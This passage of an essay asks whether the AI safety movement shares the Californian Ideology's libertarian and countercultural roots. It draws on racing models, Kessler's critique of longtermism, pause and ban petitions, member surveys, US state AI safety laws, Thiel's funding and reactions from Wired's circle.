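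Grace says that she made the numbers up and that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of research. Suppose extinction is a loss of 1,000 units. Building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of just under 1%. But a player who is certain that the other will build should also build at any risk below 90%, however terrible extinction is, because in this simple game a second builder adds no danger. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would have to be more than 92% sure that the other player will build before building made sense. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on believing that others will build regardless, which is flat inevitability again. Yudkowsky, who according to Torres puts the chance of annihilation above 95%, would have no reason to race in this game even if he were certain that the other player would build.

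In reality a second builder probably does add danger, since both will hurry. Grace tried a fuller model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety, and half of each side's safety work also helps the other. In one example, the rival put all its effort into speed and an unsafe AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom. The other player's best strategy was still to put everything into safety, because making the rival's AI safer was worth more than a chance of winning. Grace doesn't think the model is very good, but it shows that "they will build it anyway" isn't enough to settle what to do.

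Some safety researchers oppose a slowdown for a reason that doesn't depend on advanced AI being inevitable. They argue that computers would keep improving during a pause, so AI might leap ahead dangerously when the pause ended.

### Kessler on the weight of the future

Barkett thinks talk of inevitability keeps people from considering other futures, whereas Asher Kessler thinks one imagined future has become so dominant that people lose sight of the past and the present. In *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, Kessler (2024) adopts Barbrook and Cameron's method of ideology critique but sets aside their description as the product of one place and period. Kessler applies the method to longtermism, which the article treats as a newer source of ideas for the leaders of technology companies.

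Its subject is "historical time", the way people relate the past, present and future to one another. In the modern idea of progress, each age leads to a better one, and the past matters because it proves things have been improving. The historian François Hartog believes the West has since moved to "presentism", in which the future looks like a catastrophe and people can hardly see beyond the present.

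According to Kessler, longtermism fits neither pattern. Longtermists give future people the same moral worth as living ones, and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest there could be 10⁴⁵ of them in the Milky Way alone. The eight billion people now alive barely count next to that number, and past lives count for even less as a guide to action. The present still matters enormously, but only because what people do now may secure or lose that future.

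Kessler is hard to cite as evidence that longtermists are determinists. Although hostile to them, Kessler says they regard neither catastrophe as inevitable nor the present as unchangeable. In this account, it is believers in progress who expect the future to arrive by itself, which puts longtermists on the opposite side from Gingrich.

Kessler objects to the effect on how people value lives. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. By that reasoning, a minor rule about AI could matter more than rescuing everyone now living in poverty. The longtermist Nick Beckstead suggested the same year that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more. Both passages are as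 damaging as Kessler thinks, but a third is less so. Bostrom once called past disasters "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Kessler gives the Holocaust and the Atlantic slave trade as examples, but Bostrom's own examples included the world wars, the plague and AIDS, and he called such events tragic for the people affected.

The second half of the article turns to resistance and to Walter Benjamin, a German Jewish critic who wrote his theses on history in 1940 while trying to escape the Nazis. Benjamin thought that people who tell history as a story of progress treat time as an empty container for events and discard the people and memories that don't fit. His remedy, which Kessler calls "actualization", was to take a discarded fragment out of the official story and set it against the present, so that the story no longer seemed natural. A general strike has a similar effect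 when it shows people for a day that life could run differently.

Kessler proposes two places to start. One is the Codrington plantation in Barbados, where slave labour helped enrich All Souls College, Oxford. Derek Parfit, whose philosophy longtermists build on, later worked at the college. Historians could reconstruct how enslaved people on the plantation refused their owners' religion and kept their own practices, and compare this with new appeals to send money to elite British universities. The other is the land that indigenous people have lost to space exploration and astronomy, which should be considered alongside any plan to settle the galaxy. Kessler doesn't expect such work to stop longtermism on its own, and suggests combining it with campaigns for global reparations.

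Grace's list of abandoned technologies resembles Benjamin's method. She too recovers half-forgotten refusals from a history usually told as steady progress, and uses them to make the present seem less inevitable. But Benjamin wanted the history of the oppressed, whereas most of Grace's examples involve scientists and regulators.

Kessler chooses not to argue on the longtermists' terms, and so says little about how likely a catastrophe is. That is reasonable against Bostrom's arithmetic, which depends on counting people who may never exist, but it is a poor response to Soares, who told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the most likely result of superintelligence is "literally everybody on the planet dying". The dead would include the descendants of the people enslaved at Codrington. Kessler also treats the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Altman and Amodei signed, as a longtermist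 argument, though the statement doesn't mention future generations.

Part of the critique still applies. Someone who expects a disaster within ten years may lose interest in old injustices and present poverty, even without thinking about the distant future. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the danger is real.

### Pause, halt, prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", it said. More than 30,000 people signed, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).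 The leading laboratories did not stop. Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company that July.

Yudkowsky's institute changed its strategy in the same year. It had worked mainly on the mathematics of making AI safe, but now thought this research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the institute would seek an international agreement "to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI". The halt would last until people's understanding had "drastically changed" and they could keep such systems away from malicious or careless users. One commenter predicted that the institute would win little political influence and would discourage technical research.

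Yudkowsky and Soares took the demand to the general public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want a treaty that would bar anyone from keeping more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They also tell readers that "Humanity could still decide not to build it," which contradicts the view that advanced AI is flatly inevitable.

On October 22, 2025, a much broader group made a shorter demand. They called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until it had "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agreed that it would be developed "safely and controllably". Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than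 50,000 signatures, five of them from Nobel laureates. The Future of Life Institute's page for the *Statement on Superintelligence* later showed 71,390.

The wording reverses Gingrich's 1995 proposal to free the market first and think about regulation later. The signatories want the ban first and put the burden of proof on whoever would lift it. The note above their demand names "many leading AI companies" as the ones trying to build superintelligence. It thus presents superintelligence as a goal of firms, which people can tell to stop, whereas Altman describes humanity as walking down a path.

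No government has imposed the prohibition, and the companies have continued to build more capable systems. This is evidence that stopping is hard, but it doesn't prove that advanced AI is inevitable, as a determinist might say. There was also no ozone treaty three years after Molina and Rowland warned about spray cans, but countries later agreed to one.

### Whether never building it would be a tragedy

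Gleiberman doubts that such people really want to stop, and cites Soares's remark from 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to extinction. Soares was milder in an interview with Nautilus that year, speaking of the "enormous amount of good" that a well-designed AI could do. But his institute has kept to the stronger view, writing in a 2024 report that failing to build smarter-than-human systems "someday would be tragic" and that it wants humanity to build them "only once we know how to do so safely". Torres quotes the report in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, sets it beside the book's sentence about deciding not to build, and accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding from readers that they want superintelligence as soon as possible.

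The complaint about candour is fair, because a reader of that sentence would hardly guess that the writers hope superintelligence will be built one day. But "as soon as possible" is misleading, because they want it built only once humanity has knowledge that they think it is nowhere near having. The remark about tragedy also counts against determinism, since people who thought superintelligence was bound to be built would have no reason to lament the possibility that it never will be.

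The hope does narrow the debate in another way. If never building superintelligence would be a tragedy, the public can discuss when and how to build it, but deciding not to build it would be a terrible mistake. Grace reports hearing people object to a slowdown by asking whether humanity should go without powerful AI until the sun swallows the Earth. This is a moral argument, however, and others in the movement reject it. One commenter on the institute's announcement urged people to accept that they are animals who will not live forever. Another favoured a moratorium on AGI that would still allow research on longer lives and space settlement, since he thought neither required AGI.

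Someone who hopes for superintelligence in 2100 and someone who never wants it can both sign the 2025 statement, because it gives only the conditions under which the ban may end. One of those conditions is the public's agreement, which it could withhold indefinitely.

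## Libertarian politics and counterculture in the safety movement

The Californian Ideology combined free-market politics with the counterculture, so a critic who attributes it to the AI safety movement has to show both. Asking governments to prohibit a product is not libertarian, but someone can sign one petition and still distrust the state in everything else. Some of the movement's founders learned to think about the future among Extropians who wanted no state at all. Many members also live around San Francisco Bay, some in shared houses that would have looked familiar to readers of the *Whole Earth Catalog*.

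### What members call themselves

The effective altruists' regular survey of their movement had 2,078 respondents in 2024. Of these, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% chose "libertarian", a smaller share than in the survey's early years. Among the respondents whose answers the organisers could match with their 2022 answers, 228 had called themselves left in 2022. By 2024, 61 of them had moved to the centre-left and one had become a libertarian.

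Libertarians are one of the largest political groups on LessWrong. An unofficial census of its users had only 279 respondents in 2024, down from 3,083 in 2016. Of those who chose a political label in 2024, 36.4% picked liberal, 27.5% libertarian and 17.8% social democrat. In 2022 libertarians were the largest group, at 33.9% against 27.3% for liberals, according to *2022 Survey Results*. With samples this small, the change could easily be chance, and the organiser also set up the "Other" option incorrectly in 2022.

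Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, has a much larger readership that overlaps with LessWrong's. The blog's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) had 5,975 respondents, 7.4% of whom viewed Donald Trump favourably. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* sorted the readers by their nearest American party, placing 65% with the Democrats, 10% with the Republicans and 22% in a mixed group of libertarians, socialists, neoreactionaries and others. The sorting is rough, and its author, who relied heavily on AI to write the code, tells readers to be suspicious of it.

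Many people in all of these groups do nothing about AI. A 2024 survey by AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, focused more closely on the safety movement. It covered about 125 alignment researchers and 250 other effective altruists. About 55% of the researchers and 80% of the effective altruists called themselves progressive to some extent. Only six people in the two samples called themselves conservative.

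| Group | Year | People who took the survey | Left of centre | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists | 2024 | 2,078 | 70% left or centre-left | 7.3% |
| LessWrong users | 2024 | 279 | 54% liberal or social democrat | 27.5% |
| Astral Codex Ten readers | 2025 | 5,975 | 65% nearest to the Democrats | part of a mixed 22% |
| Alignment researchers | 2024 | about 125 | about 55% progressive | no separate figure |

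Everyone in the table volunteered, and nobody knows how they differ from people who didn't. How a survey recruits people can change its results considerably. Among Astral Codex Ten readers who identified as effective altruists in 2024, 15.3% were libertarians, twice the share in the movement's own survey that year. The blog's readers also do not represent people who fear AI well, since only 43% of them in 2025 were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from it. AE Studio offered to give $40 to charity for each participant. It recruited through posts on two websites, so it probably missed researchers who don't read them.

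Even so, only a very unusual bias could hide a libertarian majority in all four groups. The labels are less helpful for judging views on regulation, which matter most here. Most of the technology founders surveyed in 2017 were Democrats too, and they wanted higher taxes but lighter regulation. An effective altruist who ticks "centre-left" might think the same.

AE Studio also used a standard test of moral values, on which the alignment researchers leaned towards "liberty" and the effective altruists leaned away from it. Yet about two-thirds of the researchers supported pausing or slowing AI development. Presumably, then, some of them dislike being told what to do but still want the state to restrain their own field. Andy Cameron's London programmers in 1995 trusted the state with hospitals but not with the internet, whereas these researchers favour liberty but would make an exception for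 AI.

### What safety groups asked legislators for

The movement's record in American state politics is better evidence than survey responses, because people can state opinions without acting on them. That record begins with SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety had set up a lobbying arm after Wiener and other policymakers asked it for help, and this new group became one of the bill's sponsors. In California, sponsors are outside organisations that promote a bill and often help to write it. The other sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI, and Economic Security California Action, which focuses mainly on economic inequality.

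The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. An outside auditor would have checked the developer every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued.

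A libertarian could accept some of this, since many libertarians think that people who injure others should compensate them, and prefer lawsuits after an injury to permits before one. Anthropic took a similar position in July 2024, when it asked Wiener to have the state punish companies for catastrophes rather than police their precautions in advance. After he adopted some of its changes, the company told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. But the safety groups had wanted the stricter version, in which the state could act before anyone was hurt.

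Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not they were used for something risky. He asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. Wiener said the new bill moved away from liability and towards transparency, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. Large developers must publish and follow their safety plans, publish a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

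Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, this time with the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that works on AI safety law. Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice, described the approach as "trust-but-verify", but legislators removed much of the verification before the final vote. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the late changes cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped contractors from the protection for whistleblowers. The analysis lists labour groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic among the supporters. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

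New York's RAISE Act, which Encode supported, became law that December. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The legislature had first passed a version that would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a milder text, closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

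Illinois restored the independent audits that California had given up. On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require annual independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits apply to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The law also includes the other two states' publication and reporting duties and requires developers to register with the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It takes effect at the start of 2027, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) puts the first audits in 2028. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reports, so companies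 will find them hard to ignore.

The Secure AI Project supported SB 315 because of the audits. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* quotes the group's policy director, Scott Wisor, complaining that AI companies "grade their own homework". WIRED, which once printed a call to end universal telephone service, was now reporting on people who wanted inspectors sent into technology companies.

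This record doesn't fit the claim that government should withdraw and markets should rule. Safety groups asked for public duties, fines and inspection in three states, and they asked for more than they got. Some wanted much more, including the Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group that has since closed. In April 2024 it published a model federal law that would have required developers to get a government permit for the most powerful systems. A permit requirement is about the strictest form of regulation short of a ban, and it is what the Extropians most disliked about how governments regulate new drugs.

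Some of the companies support these laws as well. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but WIRED quotes its head of global affairs as saying that its AI policy is now oriented around passing similar state laws. A company that already publishes a safety plan loses little when a state requires one, and three matching laws are easier to obey than fifty different ones. The companies' support is therefore good evidence that the laws are mild, but weak evidence that the people who wanted permits are libertarians. Alexander once complained that socialists took effective altruists for "hypercapitalists" while Silicon Valley took them for communist bureaucrats, and the bills suggest that Silicon Valley was slightly closer to the truth.

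### Thiel's money and other libertarian traces

Many people in the early AI safety movement were sceptical of state intervention, and for more than a decade they mostly tried to steer the industry from inside rather than through government. One of their early funders was Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal, early investor in Facebook and one of America's best-known libertarians. He began giving to Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute in 2006 and became one of its largest early donors, contributing more than a million dollars in all. In those years he also funded research into floating cities beyond the reach of any government, and in 2009 he wrote that he no longer believed "freedom and democracy are compatible".

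Yudkowsky helped persuade Thiel to invest early in DeepMind, whose founders had come to one of the institute's conferences. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Thiel and Elon Musk, who both distrusted Google, put money into OpenAI. Thiel's connection with the institute therefore helped start the AI race that its members now want to stop. Thiel also funded the institute when few others would, and a critic can fairly doubt whether it would have survived without him.

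Thiel's money doesn't show what the institute's staff believed about the state, though. He was a libertarian who wanted the technology built, and they later decided that nobody should build it. At the Oxford Union in January 2023, he recalled that they had set out to build a friendly superintelligence. By about 2015, he said, they had turned into a sort of Burning Man camp, and had gone from transhumanists to Luddites in fifteen years.

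Prediction markets are a more lasting trace. People use them to bet on future events, and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of how likely the event is. Katja Grace, whose model of an AI race showed when staying out is the better choice, bets on everything from riots to her own love life. The idea comes from economists who, like Friedrich Hayek, admire prices because they combine what many people know. But people can use prices to estimate probabilities without wanting markets to run the country. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that voters choose a society's goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to reach them, which would still be a form of government, though a strange one. Hanson advised a Pentagon project that was one of the first serious attempts to build such a market. Officials cancelled it in 2003 when senators objected to bets on terrorism.

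Cryptocurrency has followed a similar pattern. Hal Finney described digital cash to the Extropians as a way to escape surveillance. Twenty-eight per cent of the Astral Codex Ten readers surveyed in 2025 owned some cryptocurrency, but more than half of these owners were only speculating. The others gave more ordinary reasons than Finney's, such as paying for a private internet connection or sending money abroad.

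Charter cities are closer to libertarian politics. They are new towns with their own laws, often run by a private company. The best known is Próspera in Honduras, which Thiel helped to fund through an investment firm. Alexander wrote a long and fairly sympathetic account of it in 2021. Effective altruists were interested because a well-run city might lift many people out of poverty. But when David Bernard and Jason Schukraft assessed the idea for them that year, they doubted that charter cities would do as much direct good per dollar as the best global health charities. People who valued private cities for the sake of freedom would be unlikely to judge them by that comparison.

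Libertarian habits show most strongly in how the movement is funded and what its members build. Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, has funded nearly every AI safety organisation, including the Center for AI Safety, which had received almost $10 million from it by 2024. For years a few private donors decided which dangers researchers were funded to study, and they did not always agree with the movement they funded. When AE Studio asked effective altruists which causes were most promising, they ranked global health and animal welfare above AI risk, but expected other effective altruists to put AI first. AE Studio noted that actual spending matched this mistaken expectation better than it matched respondents' own views.

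Private funding is libertarian when the donor thinks gifts should replace taxes, but not in itself, since trade unions and environmental campaigns rely on donations too. Open Philanthropy instead used much of its money to get governments to do more. Its unelected donor could still choose which government action to ask for.

The decision to found companies is harder to explain away. People who feared a machine that could kill everyone started or joined DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, hoping to build it more safely than somebody else would. In 2022, Alexander compared the result to a world in which oil companies and environmentalists belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. Other people might have turned to a ministry or a treaty. This trust in a well-meaning start-up is the part of the safety movement that *Wired*'s readers of 1995 would have recognised at once.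 It also divides the movement, since other members argue that the big AI companies should not exist.

### Morozov on markets and public institutions

Evgeny Morozov, a longtime critic of Silicon Valley's faith in technical fixes, thinks the trust in companies comes from the belief in AGI itself. In *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2023 essay for the New York Times, he called this belief "A.G.I.-ism" and described it as an offspring of neoliberalism, the view that markets should organise as much of life as possible. He thought its believers, like neoliberals, expect private firms to do better than public bodies, help people adapt to social problems instead of removing the causes, and value efficiency above an institution's other possible aims.

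Morozov's main example was Uber, which used investors' money to offer cheap rides. Cities came to hope that it could replace public transport, but prices rose once the investors wanted a profit. He expected AGI to follow the same course. Schools, hospitals and government offices would first get nearly free help, and would later depend on whoever sold it. He thought even a perfectly safe AGI would have this effect, so people who worried only about its safety were missing the larger danger.

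Part of Morozov's argument is a reasonable forecast about companies. An AI firm that has borrowed tens of billions of dollars for data centres must eventually charge enough to repay the debt. But Morozov also claims that the belief that AGI is possible carries a preference for markets. If that were true, people who expect AGI soon should want private companies to develop it, and many do not. Later in 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international body called MAGIC, which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member governments would shut down all other work on it. This would be a state monopoly, and someone would propose it only if they thought AGI was both possible and dangerous.

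The four American bills are better evidence for Morozov than MAGIC is against him, because states passed three of them. None of the four takes a model out of private hands. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that in Illinois the auditor checks whether a company has followed the safety framework it wrote for itself. The company also picks and pays the auditor. Nobody asks whether a public university or a health service should own such a system instead. The announcement that Newsom had signed SB 53, Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presents the law in its title as a benefit to the industry.

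Libertarians want a small state, but the economists who inspired neoliberalism wanted a state strong enough to make markets work, with courts, central banks and competition rules. Private auditors who reassure investors and customers would suit these economists well. The safety movement's support for audits is therefore good evidence that it isn't libertarian, but weak evidence that it doesn't prefer markets.

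One clear exception is SB 53's consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers who cannot afford to rent their own. Economic Security Project (2025) welcomed it as a public option, like public health insurance that competes with private insurers. Barbrook and Cameron would have approved, since they wanted governments to build networks that ordinary citizens could use. The idea fits Economic Security California Action's purposes better than those of the safety groups, which were unlikely to campaign for more computing on their own. But the safety groups sponsored both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047 with CalCompute included, and a movement that objected to public ownership on principle would have asked Wiener to remove it.

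Someone might reply that the state can be as undemocratic as the market. A movement that wants experts to decide what the public may build is not libertarian, but it may not trust the public either. Nick Bostrom argued in 2019 that controlling very dangerous technologies might take "historically unprecedented degrees of preventive policing" or global government, which would have horrified Max More and many socialists. MAGIC would put advanced AI development under a single laboratory, answerable to diplomats and its own scientists. Even the mild SB 53 became less open to the public as it moved through the legislature. According to the Assembly's analysis, developers no longer have to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally, and instead give summaries to a state emergency office, which keeps them secret.

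The complaint that the safety movement favors rule by experts is partly fair, but it replaces the charge of libertarianism rather than adding to it. A critic cannot easily accuse the same people of wanting no government and of wanting a government of philosophers. In practice, elected legislators amended the bills, elected governors vetoed one and signed the others, and safety groups lost several of the arguments. Those groups had money and expertise that most citizens lack, but so did the companies opposing them. If this is rule by experts, it is the ordinary kind that shapes laws on medicines and aircraft. The complaint would apply more strongly to a secret international laboratory.

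### Group houses and Burning Man

Some of the Bay Area's safety researchers live in shared houses. Grace came to San Francisco on holiday in 2008 and ended up living in a house in Santa Clara with more than a dozen others, who argued about philosophy papers. She later lived in several more shared houses around the Bay, and her friends gave theirs names like the Outpost and the Bailey. In other houses, adults raise and teach their children together. At one house on the border of Berkeley and Oakland, residents have invented a secular version of the Jewish Friday dinner, where they sing about supply lines and grocery stores.

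As the song shows, these residents are grateful for grocery stores, unlike the people who left the city for communes in 1968 to stop depending on them. They organise their food shopping on a chat server. But like the New Communalists, they want to live by their own rules among friends who share an unusual view of the future. A few have given away their savings because they thought that money would soon be worthless or that everyone would soon be dead. Others have arranged for companies to freeze their bodies after they die.

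The houses also matter because friends and housemates have paid and employed each other. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, its head, Holden Karnofsky, was living with the OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano and engaged to Daniela Amodei, who later helped to found Anthropic. Open Philanthropy disclosed these connections, but an outsider with a good objection to the grant would still have found it hard to be heard in that household. Barbrook and Cameron paid little attention to such friendships, which may explain who got money, and for what, better than anyone's opinion of the free market does.

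Polyamory, having several partners with everyone's knowledge, attracts much of the curiosity about the scene. It is more common there than elsewhere, but it is still a minority preference. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 20.4% of respondents preferred it and 55.1% preferred monogamy. Only 15 people out of 270 had more than one partner at the time. As for group houses, 19% lived with housemates, while 23.1% lived alone and 39.9% lived with a partner or spouse. Astral Codex Ten's readers look more conventional still, with 44% married in 2025, compared with 41% of the American public.

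Psychedelic use is harder to measure. In an Astral Codex Ten survey, 113 readers, or about 2%, said they had tried ayahuasca, a strong hallucinogen from South America. LSD and mushrooms are easier to get and probably more popular. Of the 37 who described their ayahuasca experience, 16 said it wasn't very interesting and 13 reported lasting benefits, including one who said it "obliterated" their atheism. The communards of the 1960s had expected such experiences to change society, but these readers wrote about their health, careers and love lives. This is roughly what Barbrook and Cameron meant when they said that the virtual class had turned self-development into a private matter.

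Burning Man, the festival that Thiel had in mind, began on a San Francisco beach in 1986 and now draws about 70,000 people to the Nevada desert each summer, where they build a temporary city, give things away and burn a large wooden figure. Some rationalists and effective altruists attend, as does much of the technology industry. Fred Turner wrote about the festival in a 2009 article on Google, whose founders had covered the walls of one building with photographs of it. He argued that it let engineers experience their work as a shared creative project, much as church had once given meaning to a Protestant factory owner's work. On this account, Burning Man is a custom of Silicon Valley as a whole, so attending it is weak evidence of whether an engineer wants to speed AI up or slow it down.

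In August 2023, a shared house near Alamo Square in San Francisco screened *Oppenheimer* for people on both sides of the argument about AI. If accelerationists and people who fear extinction can live in similar houses and go to the same parties, the houses do not explain why they disagree.

Unusual living arrangements alone do not match the counterculture described in "The Californian Ideology", which supplied the belief that technology would finish the liberation the hippies had begun, and with it the feeling of being a rebel. The closest equivalent among the rationalists is the idea that people should first learn to think clearly and then try to save the world. Berkeley's Center for Applied Rationality has taught this in workshops since 2012. The hope of improving society by starting with one's own mind recalls the 1960s, and here the way of life does become something like a creed. But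 the center's techniques come largely from psychologists who study errors of judgement, and a person can learn them all without concluding that AI is dangerous.

Members also like to think of themselves as unconventional. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, encourages his followers to be "moral weirdos" whom later generations may admire. But unlike the hippies, who didn't limit their rebellion, members are often advised to treat their weirdness as limited and save it for the things that matter most. For example, a lobbyist who wants a senator to take extinction seriously would do well to wear a suit and keep quiet about her living arrangements.

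We can't infer much from this about people who work elsewhere. In the effective altruists' 2024 survey, about a third of respondents lived in the United States and 13.5% in Britain. London had the largest share of any city, with 6.7%, followed by the Bay Area with 5.7% and Washington with 3.8%. Most lived outside the main centres. The Bay Area's share would be higher in a survey of AI safety researchers alone, because several of their largest organisations are in Berkeley. Even so, a civil servant who tests models for the British government or a congressional aide in Washington works, and usually lives, independently of the communes. Commitment doesn't depend on living in California either. Of the respondents in Oxford, 72% put themselves in the most engaged category, compared with roughly half in London and Washington.

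Some older members think the movement is becoming too respectable, complaining that its leading organisations now hire graduates of famous universities, seek meetings with officials and avoid talking about ethics in case it puts people off. One sign they look for is whether anybody at a retreat still refuses meat. Nearly half of the effective altruists surveyed in 2024 were vegan or vegetarian, so avoiding meat is a far more common departure from ordinary life among them than polyamory. The habit originated outside California. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose arguments about animals and poverty inspired many of them, gave up meat as a student at Oxford after a conversation over lunch in 1970.

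## Accelerationists and the original circle around Wired

The Californian Ideology may fit two other groups better than it fits the safety movement. One is the writers Barbrook and Cameron attacked in 1995, several of whom have since given their views on AI. The other is the accelerationists, who are newer and richer. Marc Andreessen, their best-known spokesman, accepts the label.

### What *Wired*'s old circle thinks of superhuman AI

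In April 2017, *Wired* published "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" by Kevin Kelly, whom Barbrook and Cameron had accused of confusing the market with evolution. Kelly argued that the fear of AI rests on five assumptions, none supported by evidence: AI is already getting smarter at an exponential rate, engineers will give it a general intelligence like ours, they can do this in silicon, intelligence has no upper limit, and a superintelligence could solve most of our problems. His main argument was that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of acorns. He added that thinking alone doesn't cure diseases, because someone still has to run experiments, which take time.

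Kelly's point about experiments is a good reason to expect slower progress than some singularitarians do. His point about the dimensions of intelligence is much weaker, because a machine could be dangerous if it surpassed people at planning, persuasion and writing software, even if it lacked other abilities. Kelly also expected engineers to build many specialised minds, but single models now write code, translate and do mathematics.

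Kevin Kelly would probably oppose a ban even if he shared the fear. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), he adopted Max More's proactionary principle, and his version ended with the rule that people should redirect a harmful technology rather than prohibit it. In *The Inevitable* (2016), he argued that the broad direction of technology is fixed but that people can choose the details. By 2023 he was comparing AI systems to interns, who are useful as long as somebody checks their work.

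Stewart Brand has said much less about AI danger, although his hopes for computers came partly from an AI laboratory. The Transnational Institute's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* quotes his 1972 report on Stanford's researchers, in which he called the spread of computers good news, "maybe the best since psychedelics". He discussed Vernor Vinge's singularity in a 1999 book, mainly as an example of change too fast for society to absorb. His foundation, which encourages people to think in terms of thousands of years, invited Vinge in 2007 to describe a future in which the singularity does not happen. Brand has also defended nuclear power and genetically modified crops against his fellow environmentalists. That suggests he is relaxed about technological risk in general, but it is weak evidence of his views on a machine that might take control.

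R. U. Sirius edited *Mondo 2000*, a psychedelic technology magazine from Berkeley that *Wired* soon overtook. He later edited a transhumanist magazine, after warning its publishers that he was "a leftist with a libertarian streak". When Sirius interviewed Émile Torres in October 2023, he was if anything the more dismissive of the two. Talk of trillions of digital people reminded him of students' stoned late-night conversations that never ended, and a LessWrong member who once approached him at a conference seemed to him like someone from a cult. He recalled that the transhumanists he worked with between 2007 and 2010 were mostly mainstream liberals who talked about living longer and hardly mentioned the far future. Neither he nor Torres was impressed by ChatGPT, and Torres was willing to bet that the singularity would not come soon, a bet that looks considerably worse now.

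George Gilder, who helped write *Cyberspace and the American Dream*, is also a skeptic. In 2020 he published a short book arguing that AI cannot think. Kelly, Sirius and Gilder disagree about politics, but all three are calm about superhuman AI because they don't expect anyone to build it. If they are typical of the culture Barbrook and Cameron described, the expectation of superhuman AI did not come from that culture.

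### Bill Joy's warning

In April 2000, *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us," a warning by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation with Ray Kurzweil at a conference that Gilder ran. Kurzweil told him that people would soon merge with robots. Joy had heard such ideas before, but he took them more seriously from an inventor with Kurzweil's record.

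Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He thought that, unlike nuclear weapons, these technologies could be misused by a small group without rare materials or large factories, and that their products might copy themselves. He expected computers by 2030 to be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought might be enough for an intelligent robot. He proposed "relinquishment", in which scientists would give up some lines of research and governments would check that they had done so, as they do with weapons treaties. He partly blamed competition within "the now-unchallenged system of global capitalism".

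The warning came from Joy, who had no safer AI to sell. At the time, Eliezer Yudkowsky still wanted to build a superhuman AI. Max More answered Joy with an essay urging people to embrace the future instead of relinquishing it.

The publisher Condé Nast had bought *Wired* in 1998, and Louis Rossetto had left by the time Joy's article appeared, so the article is little evidence of what the magazine's founders thought. It is some evidence about class, because Joy had all the advantages of the virtual class and more. If social position alone produced the Californian Ideology, he should have been one of its most contented believers.

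### Andreessen's manifesto

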